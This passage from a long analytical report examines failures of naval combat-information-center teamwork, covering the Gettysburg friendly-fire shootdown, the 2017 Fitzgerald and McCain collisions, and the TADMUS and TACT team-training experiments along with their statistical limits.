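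Investigators wrote that, before the night of the shootdown, the captain could have understood the equipment faults and the team's poor proficiency and reduced the risk from both. This seems fair. With eleven IFF faults logged a day, he could have required a voice check with the carrier before firing at any track without an IFF reply, or made the state of the IFF part of every watch turnover. On this view, his most important mistakes came before 2:23 a.m., and the shot was wrong because he relied on equipment he had reason to distrust. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators also faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology.

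In his essay, Eyer puts more weight on what the captain could not have known. He argues that the Navy rushed the Gettysburg's command-and-decision software into service with faults it did not disclose to the crew, and that these faults delayed PPLI messages, electronic warfare reports and mode 5 replies. He got this information from unofficial contacts while the investigation was still under way. The table compares his main claims with what the Navy later made public.

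| Eyer, February 2025 | The Navy's report and briefing, December 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The battle watch captain could have stopped the engagement but did not | No order for almost five minutes | Confirmed |
| A helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage | Reduced SPY-1 coverage until shortly before the shots | Confirmed |
| A software fault held up mode 5 replies | An IFF software fault that affected ships across the fleet | Largely confirmed |
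| The same software held up PPLI messages | A PPLI problem, with no cause given in public accounts | Partly confirmed |
| CEC was down, and the ship had not reported it | Faults in CEC; unreported IFF failures | Partly confirmed |
| A warning from the carrier did not get through | People ignored or did not hear cease-fire calls | Partly confirmed |
| The Navy certified the ship despite poor performance in training | Poor watchstander proficiency and a shortened group sail | Partly confirmed |
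| The computers held up an electronic warfare report | Nothing in public accounts | Unconfirmed |
| The Navy knew of major software faults and did not tell the crew | Nothing in public accounts | Unconfirmed |

Eyer went too far in calling the engagement "inevitable". In his own essay, he describes several people who could have stopped it and says the ship might have avoided the shootdown by following its procedures. He was right about much else, including the fleet-wide software problem, which the crew could not have fixed by itself. That problem made a wrong identification much more likely, but the team could still have radioed the carrier to ask which aircraft were in the air, and the ship's log recorded the IFF failures.

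His claim about certification remains in dispute. A senior Navy official told reporters that fleet commanders certify ships to deploy only if the ships have the people, training and equipment for the mission. That is hard to reconcile with the report's finding of "deficient unit and force watchstander proficiency". Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who endorsed the report, accepted some of the blame: "I failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" within the strike group. Eyer had predicted that the Navy would put all the blame on one captain. The report criticizes the captain most heavily but does not blame him alone.

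The consequences for individuals are mostly secret. A new captain replaced Hodges in January 2025. Air Force Times writes that the Navy relieved Hodges, but in the Navy "relieved" can mean either a routine handover or a firing, and The Washington Times reports that his standard two-year tour had ended. Eyer also wrote that the Navy had not fired Hodges, though he thought Hodges's career was over. A senior official told reporters that the Navy had taken action across "all the operators involved", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. The measures could range from making someone requalify for a watch to starting proceedings under military law.

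### The remedies

By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software faults. The money covers Aegis deficiencies found while more than 30 Navy ships fought in the region, not only those that contributed to this shootdown. Officials said the IFF fault affected more than cruisers and that they were working with contractors to fix it "across the board".

The Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, which develops tactics and trains crews for the surface fleet, is leading 15 training initiatives. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of units and commands so they could change their own practices. The Navy also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to put lessons from accidents into future training.

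It is difficult to judge how well these measures are working. In December 2025, officials said the software repairs were still in progress, and no public record from 2026 seems to show how many ships have the corrected software or how many of the 15 initiatives are complete. Shukla, writing in August 2026, reports that flight operations fell sharply and air-defense procedures became more restrictive after the shootdown, but gives no results for the later repairs or training.

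The Gettysburg has since deployed again with the carrier Gerald R. Ford's strike group and returned to Norfolk, according to Naval Surface Force Atlantic's *USS Gettysburg Returns to Naval Station Norfolk from U.S. Southern Command Missions*. The Navy evidently considered the ship fit for service, but missions for Southern Command, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean, are unlikely to have tested its team against missile attacks like those in the Red Sea.

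The software repairs should make a friendly aircraft less likely to appear as unknown. They will not ensure that a new watch team learns the IFF failed an hour earlier, or that the battle watch captain answers a report of an engagement. Both depend on the training, and the Navy has said little in public about what the 15 initiatives teach.

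## The 2017 Fitzgerald and McCain collision investigations

In 2017, the crews of two Aegis destroyers lost track of their surroundings in peacetime. The Fitzgerald collided with the container ship ACX Crystal off Japan on 17 June, killing seven Fitzgerald sailors. The John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore on 21 August, killing ten McCain sailors. Poor work in CIC contributed heavily to the Fitzgerald collision. It contributed much less to the McCain collision, where the main failure was confusion over steering.

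### What CIC owes the bridge

CIC has to keep a second picture of nearby ships for the officer of the deck on the bridge, and warn that officer when a ship will come too close. A 34-member team studied the accidents for the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), which says standing orders make CIC's watchstanders primary advisers to the officer of the deck on safe navigation. These watchstanders include the TAO and the surface warfare coordinator, who handles ships much as the air-defense coordinator handles aircraft.

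The CIC team can use radar, lookouts' reports, tracks from other ships and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which merchant ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. The team uses these to work out how close each vessel will pass and to recommend a safe course. The officer of the deck should ask CIC to confirm what the bridge sees and to check a planned turn.

Warships need to transmit Automatic Identification System (AIS) signals more than merchant ships do, because they are designed to be hard to detect on radar and a merchant crew may notice one late. In all three of the Navy's 2017 collisions in the western Pacific, the Navy ship was receiving AIS signals but not transmitting its own.

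The second picture catches mistakes only if it is independent of the first. If the bridge and CIC both rely on one badly adjusted radar, they can both miss the same ship.

### The Fitzgerald's last half hour

The U.S. Navy kept its main investigations secret to protect itself in court and published a shorter account, *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. Much of what the public knows about the Fitzgerald's CIC comes from an internal report by Rear Admiral Brian Fort, which Navy Times (2019) obtained and compared with court testimony.

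The destroyer was heading south at about 20 knots across a busy shipping lane, in calm seas and clear visibility. Lieutenant Natalie Combs, the TAO, was on watch with Lieutenant Irian Woodley from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m. Lieutenant (junior grade) Sarah Coppock was officer of the deck on the bridge. The table follows the Navy's published timeline.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:00 to 11:05 p.m. | The captain, the executive officer and the navigator leave the bridge |
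| 1:08 a.m. | The Fitzgerald crosses about 650 yards ahead of another ship; nobody tells the captain |
| 1:10 | The Crystal is 11 nautical miles away, ahead and to the right; watchstanders try to start a radar track on it and fail |
| 1:17 | Coppock plots a vessel, perhaps the Crystal and perhaps another ship, and calculates that it will pass 1,500 yards away |
| 1:20 | The junior officer of the deck sees the Crystal and reports that its course will cross the destroyer's |
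| 1:22 | The junior officer recommends slowing; Coppock answers that this would complicate the picture |
| 1:25 | The Crystal is 3 miles away and closing fast |
| 1:27 | Coppock orders a right turn, cancels it, then orders more speed and a hard left turn; nobody carries out the new orders |
| 1:29 | A more senior sailor takes the helm and carries them out |
| 1:30:34 | The ships collide |

A CIC operator who measured the Crystal's bearing and range at 1:10 and 1:15 could have warned the bridge fifteen minutes before the collision. The Crystal came eight miles closer between 1:10 and 1:25, a closing speed of 32 knots. At that rate it would have covered the last three miles by about 1:30:38, within seconds of the actual collision, though the match is partly luck because the Navy rounded the distances. Neither ship maneuvered until about the last minute, so the Crystal's bearing from the destroyer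 must have stayed nearly constant as the range shrank, which is the standard sign of a coming collision.

Fort found "zero communication" between CIC and the bridge before the Crystal appeared. Navy Times' *Worse than you thought* (2019) reports that Coppock distrusted the CIC team and avoided talking to it. The CIC team, for its part, did not know about several merchant ships within ten miles.

A separate track from CIC might have settled the disagreement on the bridge. The junior officer of the deck had warned of the danger, but Coppock's calculation seemed to show a safe distance. If CIC had reported two ships close together, one of them on a steady bearing, she would have had reason to doubt that she had plotted the right ship.

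### Broken equipment and what the crew did about it

The Fitzgerald's surface-search radar, the SPS-67, was officially working but had deteriorated. CIC operators could not adjust it remotely because the controls were broken, and someone had put masking tape over a dead button. The crew had requested new buttons 194 days before the collision. A separate radar console had been broken for at least four months. The review team's comparison of the accidents also lists the SPY radar as off.

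The radar could track 50 contacts automatically, but the crew had turned this feature off because they thought it caused problems. One petty officer therefore tracked four or five vessels by hand, pressing a button about 1,000 times an hour. Fort testified that this was a lot of activity but not vigilance.

AIS could have shown CIC the three large merchant ships approaching the Fitzgerald without relying on radar, since all three were transmitting. Navy leaders said publicly that the crew had not used it. One reason, Fort found, was that the AIS laptop sat behind other consoles, crashed constantly and could short out if anyone moved its cables.

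Higher commands share responsibility for the broken equipment. For example, a schedule change canceled an April repair visit for the electronic navigation system. But a Defense News newsletter about Fort's findings warns against using the broken equipment to excuse the watchstanders, which seems right. The junior officer of the deck saw the Crystal without radar ten minutes before the collision, and CIC could have asked the bridge what it saw. Some reported faults were also operator errors. One sailor complained that the radar was not picking up targets but did not know how to make it do so, and others used the rain setting when there was no rain.

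Fort found a stack of department paperwork at Combs's desk and concluded that she was "most likely consumed and distracted" by it for the first three and a half hours of her watch. The surface warfare coordinator left for a restroom break without a relief, much as an operator on the Stark had done, and returned minutes before the collision.

*Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a civilian agency, attributes the collision primarily to the bridge team's failure to take early action. It lists poor communication and cooperation between the bridge and CIC as a contributing cause, along with the captain's planning, the Navy's oversight of scheduling, training and fatigue, and the Crystal's late response.

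### Sleep and qualifications

The crew's time ashore ended at 6 a.m. on 16 June. The ship then loaded ammunition, practiced helicopter landings and ran small boats until about 11 p.m. Anyone who had been up since 6 a.m. without a nap had been awake for nineteen and a half hours when the ships collided. The review team judged fatigue a contributing factor in both fatal collisions. The Washington Times (2021) quotes a later government finding that bridge watchstanders on both ships had "little to no sleep" the night before. Because that finding concerns the bridge, it is weaker evidence of how alert the people in CIC were.

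About three weeks after the collision, Fort's investigators tested 22 of the Fitzgerald's officers on the navigation rules. The average score was 59 percent, with three officers above 80 percent and seven below 50. The executive officer, who declined to take the test, objected that the officers had spent those weeks on memorials and other duties.

The investigators also gave the test to officers of another destroyer, who did about as badly. Poor knowledge of the rules therefore cannot by itself explain the Fitzgerald's collision, but the result suggests that other ships were running a similar risk. The Navy's review also covered a lesser collision and a grounding, and all four ships involved had passed their navigation certifications.

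### How the charges ended

The captain, Commander Bryce Benson, was asleep in his cabin when the Crystal hit it. The Navy removed him and Combs from their jobs and gave both nonjudicial punishment, then brought criminal charges. According to USNI News' *Navy Drops Homicide Charges USS Fitzgerald Commander, Junior Officers* (2018), the Navy dropped negligent homicide charges in June 2018 but sent Benson and Combs to courts-martial on charges that included dereliction of duty resulting in death. It dropped all criminal charges against Woodley and sent him to a board of inquiry, which decides whether an officer stays in the Navy.

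The preliminary hearing officer had recommended a board of inquiry for Combs too, but the admiral in charge of the cases overruled him. Benson and Combs argued that senior leaders had made a fair trial impossible. In April 2019, the Navy decided to drop the remaining charges and issue letters of censure instead, as USNI News' *Navy Set to Drop All Criminal Charges Against Fitzgerald CO, Junior Officer* (2019) reported. A board of inquiry later let Combs leave with an honorable discharge, according to Stars and Stripes' *Board finds no reason to separate USS Fitzgerald lieutenant*. Coppock had pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty at a court-martial in 2018.

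The case against Combs never went to trial, so no court tested Fort's inference about the paperwork. The stack on her desk is good evidence that she had the paperwork with her, but weaker evidence of how she spent three and a half hours.

### The McCain's steering

The McCain's captain was on the bridge from 1:15 a.m. At about 5:19, in the crowded approach to Singapore, he saw the helmsman struggling to both steer and control the speed, and ordered another sailor to take over the throttles. The watch team accidentally transferred the steering to that sailor's console as well. The helmsman reported that he had lost steering, although the steering system was working.

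The captain then ordered the ship to slow. The sailor at the throttles did not realize they were no longer linked and slowed only the left propeller shaft. The right shaft kept turning at the higher speed for another 68 seconds and pushed the ship left, toward the Alnic. The ships collided three minutes and 19 seconds after the accidental transfer.

Three of the sailors on the McCain's bridge were on loan from the cruiser Antietam, which had different steering controls. Two of them had officially qualified on the day they reported aboard. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) attributes the accident to the three failings in its title.

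The official accounts of the McCain collision differ on CIC's role. The review team lists basic failures by both the bridge and CIC teams as contributing factors. The U.S. Navy's collision report has detailed findings on steering, training and leadership, but none mentions CIC. According to its timeline, the crew had the Alnic on radar half an hour before the collision but did not discuss how to maneuver around it and nearby ships.

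CIC could perhaps have urged the bridge earlier to keep more distance from other ships, since the McCain was passing some as close as 600 yards. Once the turn began, CIC could have told the bridge how fast the Alnic was closing, because nobody there clearly understood this. But the Alnic was only about 580 yards away when the helmsman reported the problem, and CIC could not have seen from a radar screen that the throttles were unlinked. The McCain collision is therefore better evidence of what happens when people do not know which console controls a system than of how CIC performs.

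Fatigue also affected the captain's planning. The executive officer and the navigator had recommended bringing in the larger, more experienced navigation team at 5 a.m., but the captain chose 6 a.m., partly to let the crew rest. The Navy thought a collision would have been unlikely if that team had been in place before the ship entered the channel.

### A quiet watch and a missile attack

The Fitzgerald's CIC team told Fort that it had been a quiet night. Military Times' *A warship doomed by confusion, indecision, and ultimately panic on the bridge* (2019) quotes Fort as describing "confusion, indecision, and ultimately panic" among the bridge team that same night. The CIC team was not concerned enough about the traffic that made the bridge team panic.

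Combat usually overloads a team. The Gettysburg's team expected a threat and had a minute or two to decide, whereas the Fitzgerald's CIC team had twenty minutes and nothing prompted them to pay attention. Passing close to other ships had also become routine. The Navy's timeline lists five occasions between 11:50 p.m. and 1:08 a.m. when vessels came within about three miles and the bridge team did not call the captain, although his orders required it. No harm resulted, which probably made it easier to skip the next call.

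A team on a quiet watch may need interruptions to stay alert, such as a required report to the bridge every few minutes. Those interruptions could be harmful during a missile attack, when the team needs fewer distractions and more time. It is impossible to tell from the Fitzgerald collision how much of the failure came from boredom, because the crew was also tired, badly trained and using poor equipment. Vigilance experiments can separate these causes by changing one at a time.

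For air defense, the collisions are most useful as evidence about habits. The TAO who advises the bridge about ships may also have to order a missile fired. A team that tapes over a dead button, leaves posts empty and does not talk to the bridge is unlikely to do everything properly when an aircraft approaches during a routine watch, as one did on the Stark.

The collisions provide little evidence of whether a team would identify an aircraft correctly or obey an order to hold fire. Neither crew faced an outside threat or had to decide whether to shoot. The SPY radar was off on both ships, so its automatic tracking could not help or mislead anyone. Investigators also studied only ships that had accidents, and many others may have had similar faults and reached port safely.

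### Watch rotations, crews and inspections after 2017

The review team recommended watch schedules that match the body's daily rhythm, such as "3-and-9", in which a sailor stands watch for three hours and is off for nine, at the same times every day. This allows eight hours of unbroken sleep only if the ship also schedules meals, training and meetings around that sleep. The cruiser Lake Champlain had such a schedule when it hit a fishing boat in May 2017, but the ship's daily routine did not support the schedule. Just before the collision, two junior sailors had taken over from four sailors senior to them who had gone to eat.

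The Navy issued a fatigue policy in 2017 and strengthened it in December 2020. In the later instruction, the Navy told surface ships to use these rotations and protect watchstanders' sleep (Navy Times, *After McCain, Fitzgerald collision reports, Navy says it's focused on fundamentals*, 2021).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2021 that ships were applying the policy unevenly and that only 14 percent of officers were getting adequate sleep. Its follow-up report, *Navy Readiness* (2023), concluded that the problems continued. According to Navy figures reported by HSToday, sailors had an average of 6.26 hours a day available for sleep and slept for 5.25. The standard is at least 7.5 hours available, 74 minutes more than sailors had. The Navy also reported that bad mattresses kept sailors awake.

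These figures do not show that sleep improved much after the collisions. The 2017 review found that sailors slept 28 percent less than the Navy's planning figure. If that figure is eight hours a night, they slept about 5.8 hours, slightly more than in 2023. The two surveys may have measured sleep differently, so this does not prove a decline. The Navy told Congress that most deployed ships had met its fatigue goals, but officials could not document this, according to Naval Technology's *US Navy must continue to address sailor fatigue, GAO says*. GAO does not appear to have published newer sleep averages in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the schedules work better now.

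Crew size is part of the reason. In 2017, some ship classes were 15 to 20 percent short of sailors in particular specialties, and the Navy had moved 49 sailors from ships under repair to ships about to deploy. By October 2023, surface ships had an average of 14 more sailors than in the summer of 2017, according to a Navy statement in Military Times' *Watchdog* (2023), which is a real gain on a destroyer with a crew of about 300. But an undated Navy Times article on another GAO report puts the shortage across carriers, surface ships and attack submarines at nearly 14,000 enlisted sailors. In the same report, 63 percent of executive officers said understaffing made it moderately to extremely difficult to do repairs at sea. The shortage therefore matters for equipment as well as sleep, since the Fitzgerald's crew had lived with broken radar controls for months.

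The review team also wanted to change how the Navy judges whether a crew is ready. Ships could face more than 200 inspections, certifications and assistance visits in three years, yet these had not revealed how poorly the bridge and CIC worked together. The team recommended testing the bridge and CIC crews together in heavy traffic and emergencies, with the captain present, and adding CIC stations to the simulators ashore. It also called for reports on near misses. The Fitzgerald had come close to another ship on 10 May 2017, and Fort thought a proper review of that incident might have exposed the problems behind the collision. The captain at the time denied that it was a near-collision.

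According to *We Are At Risk of Forgetting the Lessons of the 2017 Collisions* (2025), published by the maritime security organization CIMSEC, the Navy marked all 112 recommended actions complete within two to three years. The article questions whether the changes lasted, because the Navy had a series of accidents in its most serious class in the year before publication, a period that included the Gettysburg shootdown. The 2017 review had told every watchstander, from the most junior sailor to the captain, to give forceful backup. Seven years later, investigators found that backup missing on the Gettysburg.

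## Laboratory studies of team decisions and team training

After the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Navy started a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). In a simulator, the program could present the same approaching aircraft to many crews, whereas an accident investigation can only reconstruct what one crew did. TADMUS recorded the mistakes air-defense teams made and tested ways to train them. The training seems to have helped, but the main experiment had only twelve teams and tested them right after their lessons.

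### TADMUS and its simulator

The researchers started from the inquiry into the shootdown. *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams* (Hutchins and Duffy, 1992) cites the inquiry's suggestion that console operators had unconsciously "distorted data flow" to fit what they already expected. *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) says that earlier Navy programs had tried to give commanders more time by processing and displaying data faster. The TADMUS researchers instead studied what people did with the data.

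A Navy laboratory in San Diego worked on displays and decision aids, and another in Orlando worked on training. Riffenburgh (1991) explains in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study* that the aim was to help people decide well in situations that happened to be stressful, and that people sometimes mistook this for an attempt to reduce the stress.

The simulator, called the Decision-Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams (DEFTT), consisted of six networked desktop computers that imitated consoles on an Aegis cruiser. Because the program's schedule was tight, the Navy adapted it from an existing anti-submarine trainer. Participants played the captain, the tactical action officer (TAO), the air-defense coordinator, the tactical information coordinator, the identification supervisor and the electronic warfare supervisor. Laboratory staff played foreign pilots, other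 ships and the admiral. Participants could listen to two voice circuits at once, and the system recorded every circuit.

The researchers set the scenarios in the Persian Gulf, where friendly, neutral and hostile countries lie close together and fly some of the same types of aircraft. They varied the workload by changing the number of contacts, and the ambiguity by changing how much the team could find out about them. In one scenario Riffenburgh describes, the ship is escorting another Navy vessel, the La Salle, when an aircraft appears from behind Iran's mountains at 8,000 feet and does not answer challenges. The team then hears a distress call from a pilot who claims to be an Iraqi escaping from Iran. At 32 miles, the aircraft has descended to 5,000 feet and is flying toward the La Salle at 400 knots, which leaves the team less than five minutes.

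The scenarios had no clear endings. A suspicious aircraft might fly away, and a team that fired might never learn how much damage it had done. Real encounters often end like this, and the unclear endings also kept teams from learning how to beat the simulator. But the researchers therefore could not grade a team by whether it had shot down the right aircraft.

Riffenburgh proposed that experienced officers play the scenarios first and agree on a value for each possible decision. In one illustration, the values run from 10 points for the best choice to minus 20 for the worst. Because the values would reflect what trained, experienced officers typically do, this method could not detect a mistake that most of them make.

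### What ten teams got wrong

*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) reports the first results, which came from pilot sessions with ten teams. Each session took up to four hours. A team spent the first 90 minutes on orientation, including about an hour of practice at the consoles, and then worked through three scenarios. The captain and TAO rated their own workload on a NASA questionnaire. An expert observer noted the team's errors, and the researchers transcribed the speech on the voice circuits to trace how errors arose.

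The observers' reports contained 148 errors, or about five per scenario. The table shows seven of the 14 kinds.

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Lost the tactical picture | 33 |
| Did not act on a message from within the team | 21 |
| Slow to detect or respond to an important contact | 15 |
| Did not inform higher authority | 11 |
| Did not use chaff, decoys or similar defenses | 11 |
| Slow to issue standard warnings | 10 |
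| Did not take the response the rules of engagement called for | 9 |

In five other cases, the team did not use information that a sensor operator had reported. Together with the 21 neglected messages, that makes 26 occasions on which the team did not use information it had been given. More equipment would not have prevented these errors, because the team already had the information.

Team members also mixed up track numbers. In one scenario, they repeatedly gave the number of a neutral aircraft, in both reports and orders, when they meant one they had declared hostile.

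Most teams did little to make an aircraft reveal its intentions. Only one team changed the ship's course to see whether an approaching aircraft would turn to follow. A few locked fire-control radar on to an aircraft, but mostly to prepare to shoot rather than to signal the pilot. Hutchins and Kowalski thought turning the ship would have been effective, but saw no fair way to mark a team down for not doing so, because no rule required it.

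The counts are only a rough guide to how often such errors happen at sea. Teams seemed to improve from one scenario to the next, and Hutchins and Kowalski attributed a few kinds of error to the artificial setting. Of the 33 cases of a lost picture, 18 came from a single scenario, so a different choice of scenarios might have produced a very different total.

The four supporting operators varied so much in skill that they affected how well experienced captains and TAOs did. Some passed information late or did not use the standard wording. For later tests, Hutchins and Kowalski decided to fill those four posts with trained assistants who would perform consistently. This suited the San Diego laboratory, which was building a decision aid for the captain and TAO and needed a fair comparison between pairs of officers. But an experiment with scripted operators cannot show whether a real identification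 supervisor would notice a mistake or speak up about it.

### The TACT experiment

The Orlando side of the program studied whole teams. Elliot Entin, Daniel Serfaty and others at the research company Alphatech designed an experiment on Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training (TACT), which teaches teams to recognize stress and change how they work together when it rises. Most public details come from two master's theses by naval officers, one by Green and the other Sperry's *Distinguishing the Communication and Coordination Differences Between Superior and Good Teams* (1995).

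Sixty people formed twelve teams of five, and nobody played the captain. Half were naval officers at the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport, Rhode Island. The rest were students at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California: 14 Navy officers, eight from the Air Force, four from the Army, three Marines and a civilian. Every TAO had done the job before, but 17 of the 60 participants had never served at sea.

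All twelve teams received basic instruction and practiced on the simulator. Each then completed two scenarios of 25 to 30 minutes, one with many contacts and one with few. After that, the experimenters divided the teams into three groups of four:

- The control group received no significant extra training.
- The TACT group learned the signs of stress and several ways to adapt to it, such as helping an overloaded teammate. It watched videos of good and bad teamwork and practiced on two more scenarios.
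- The "TACT plus" group received the same training, and its TAOs also gave the team a short situation report every three minutes.

Each team then completed two more scenarios. Two officers at each site scored performance and teamwork on scales from 1 to 7. Green reports these averages:

| Group | Performance before | Performance after | Gain in performance | Gain in teamwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
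| Control | 3.56 | 3.58 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| TACT | 3.56 | 4.28 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| TACT plus | 4.69 | 5.52 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The control group barely changed, while the trained groups gained most of a point. Green calculated that chance alone would produce differences this large in about one experiment in a hundred. That figure probably overstates the certainty, because the analysis treated the 24 scores as independent when each team had supplied two.

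The comparison with the control group also doesn't separate the effect of the lessons from that of practice, because the trained teams had extra time on the simulator. Practice alone probably does not explain the whole gain, because the control teams did not improve between their first two scenarios and their last two. A better control group would still have had the same amount of practice as the trained teams, with an unrelated lesson.

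The evidence that the TAO's situation reports helped is weaker. After training, the TACT plus teams scored 1.24 points higher than the TACT teams, but they had already scored 1.13 points higher before training. The reports can account for only about a tenth of a point in extra gain, and Green did not test whether that gain could be due to chance. In the reports' favor, the TACT plus teams improved as much as the others even though their higher starting scores left them less room to improve.

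The scores also depend on the raters. Paired raters agreed fairly well, at 0.79 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. The Monterey raters were more lenient than those in Newport, but each group had two teams at each site, so this should not have favored any one group. A more serious problem is that the raters, who listened to the teams on headphones, would have heard a TAO giving a report every three minutes. If they expected the training to work, this could have led them to give higher scores without noticing.

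The experiment provides little evidence that the training protects a team against stress, which was its purpose. Participants found the busy scenarios harder. Among the teams Sperry studied, TAOs rated their workload at 13.6 in busy scenarios and 9.4 in quiet ones. But Green found no significant difference in performance between the two kinds of scenario. The training seems to have made teams better in general, but the simulator may not have put them under enough stress to test the theory.

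### Information before anyone asks for it

The researchers expected the training to work by giving team members a shared mental model. A mental model is a person's understanding of how something works, used to explain what is happening and predict what will happen next. Team members share one when they understand the situation and each other's jobs in the same way. An operator who knows what the TAO is worried about can send the relevant fact before the TAO asks, so the team spends less time on questions when it is busiest.

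The anticipation ratio measures how often this happens:

**anticipation ratio = messages a person receives without asking ÷ requests that person makes**

Sperry gives the example of a person who receives 3.3 unrequested messages a minute and makes 2.1 requests a minute, for a ratio of 1.57. Over ten minutes, that is 33 messages and 21 requests. If this person is the TAO, operators can raise the ratio by reporting information before the TAO asks for it, as when the identification supervisor reports "4127, mode 3 only, no encrypted reply." Five such reports in place of five requests would change the count to 38 messages and 16 requests, and raise the ratio to 2.38.

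Sperry tested whether better teams had higher ratios. He ranked the twelve teams by their performance after training, regardless of which training they had received, and compared the top four with the bottom three. Two psychologists had sorted the teams' messages by type as the scenarios ran. Across all messages, the top teams had a ratio of 1.97 and the bottom teams 1.65. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten, so it only weakly supports the theory.

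Some of the other results contradicted the theory. Sperry found that the ratio of information operators sent the TAO to information the TAO requested was 3.42 on the bottom teams and 1.69 on the top teams. The bottom teams' ratio was higher because their TAOs asked for information less often, about once every four minutes compared with about once every two on the top teams, not because their operators sent more. Sperry suggests that the better TAOs knew which details they still needed.

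A high ratio can therefore mean that a team anticipates its leader's needs well, that the leader has stopped asking questions, or that operators are sending more messages that nobody needs. A TAO who asked whether the IFF was working before firing would lower the ratio, but the question might keep the ship from shooting down an aircraft by mistake. Training a team toward a higher ratio makes little sense without checking whether the TAO ends up with a more accurate picture.

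The theory also predicts that teams will rely more on unrequested messages as the work gets harder. In the quiet scenarios, the ratio rose from 1.67 in the first eleven minutes to 2.29 in the last part. But in the busy scenarios it fell from 2.09 to 1.45, as teams relied more on requests even after training.

Other differences between the top and bottom teams have more obvious practical uses. Top teams acknowledged messages about 2.1 times a minute, compared with 1.3 for bottom teams. Operators on the bottom teams asked each other to carry out tasks more than twice as often as those on the top teams. Sperry thinks many of these requests were reminders of tasks the TAO had already ordered, such as sending a warning at a set range. TAOs on the top teams also spoke more to people outside the ship. Sperry found no reliable link between a team's performance and its members' time at sea or in CIC.

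Most of this evidence is suggestive at best. Sperry tested 56 measures of communication, and with the usual threshold about three would look significant by chance even if the two sets of teams were identical. The top teams also received much better marks for teamwork, but the same officers scored both teamwork and performance. A rater who thinks a team is doing well may give it high marks for everything.

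### The leader's situation report

The three-minute reports in TACT plus were meant to build a shared mental model directly. Once the TAO has described the situation, operators need to report only what differs from that description. In the track 4127 example, a TAO might say, "4127 is probably an airliner off its route. I want to know at once if it descends or turns on a radar." Everyone then knows what the TAO believes and what would change that belief.

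Operators may adopt the TAO's view and stop looking for evidence against it. Sperry summarizes an earlier experiment by the same company at Monterey, in which teams coordinated with less talk when the leader shared an assessment but made more errors. Green raises the same concern and recommends teaching operators to speak up when they disagree, since one of them may know a critical fact that the TAO doesn't.

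TACT did not test whether an operator would correct a mistake in the TAO's report. On the Gettysburg in 2024, the team wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. A TAO who announced this every three minutes could have spread the mistake further, or exposed it if someone who knew better was listening and willing to object. The report's wording probably matters as much as its frequency, and ending with a question about what might be wrong seems safer than only stating a conclusion.

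### Cross-training, stress exposure and self-correction

The other training methods use similar ideas, but there is less public evidence for them as Aegis training. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris write in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* that TADMUS experiments showed gains from stress exposure training and from training team leaders, but do not report the number of teams or the size of the gains.

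**Cross-training** teaches people their teammates' jobs. An identification supervisor might hear a briefing on the electronic warfare console, watch someone use it, or spend a few sessions operating it. This should help the supervisor see which reports its operator needs and when that operator is overloaded. Green notes that a team also needs some cross-training before its members can take over each other's work.

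Researchers have mostly tested cross-training on small, newly formed teams doing simplified tasks, conditions very different from those of a watch team at sea. The TACT experiment cannot show the effect of cross-training because every team, including the control teams, heard the same briefings on all the posts. Navy officers get a similar kind of training when they serve at other posts before qualifying for a watch, as on the Stennis, but without a comparison group it is unclear how much this helps.

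Knowing a teammate's job may not be enough when events don't go as planned. *Training Adaptive Teams* (2010), a study that used simulated drone missions, recommends "perturbation training", in which instructors disrupt a team's usual way of coordinating so that it has to find another. In CIC, an instructor could cut one voice circuit halfway through an exercise and see whether the electronic warfare supervisor's reports still reached the TAO.

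**Stress exposure training** begins by teaching students what stress is and how it affects people. They then learn techniques for handling it and practice them in increasingly stressful scenarios. McCarthy and colleagues describe a lesson in which a combat systems coordinator loses the data link while the TAO demands to know what happened. In the first version, the coordinator shouts over the circuit, blames the tactical information coordinator and leaves the rest of the team waiting for direction. In the second, the coordinator relaxes tense neck muscles, thinks "I can handle this", and asks the team for information. The link's frequency turns out to have changed, and the coordinator restores the connection.

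Calm behavior clearly helps in this story, but the fault is also easy to fix once somebody asks about it. On the Gettysburg, the identification equipment was unreliable for hours. Staying calm would not have repaired it, but might have made it easier for an operator to tell the captain about the fault.

The psychologist Kimberly Smith-Jentsch and colleagues developed **guided team self-correction**, a way of debriefing a team after an exercise. The instructor asks questions and lets the team work out for itself where information got lost or who needed help, rather than telling the team what it did wrong, as in a conventional debrief. McCarthy and colleagues call this kind of guidance a key factor in learning teamwork.

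The method suits an air-defense team because the instructor often cannot see why an error happened. If the TAO ignored a report of a friendly radar signal, only the TAO knows whether the report was inaudible, unclear or unconvincing. Each explanation needs a different remedy. But the method depends on junior people being willing to describe a senior officer's mistake in front of that officer, which forceful backup also requires during a watch.

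The TACT teams were a poor test of operators' willingness to correct a superior. Nearly all the participants were officers of similar rank, and many were classmates. On a ship, the identification supervisor may be a young petty officer and the TAO a lieutenant who helps decide that sailor's future. One questionnaire in the experiment addressed the issue directly, asking participants whether it was a bad idea to point out a teammate's error during a mission and whether checking the TAO for mistakes weakened the TAO's authority. Neither Green nor Sperry analyzed the answers.

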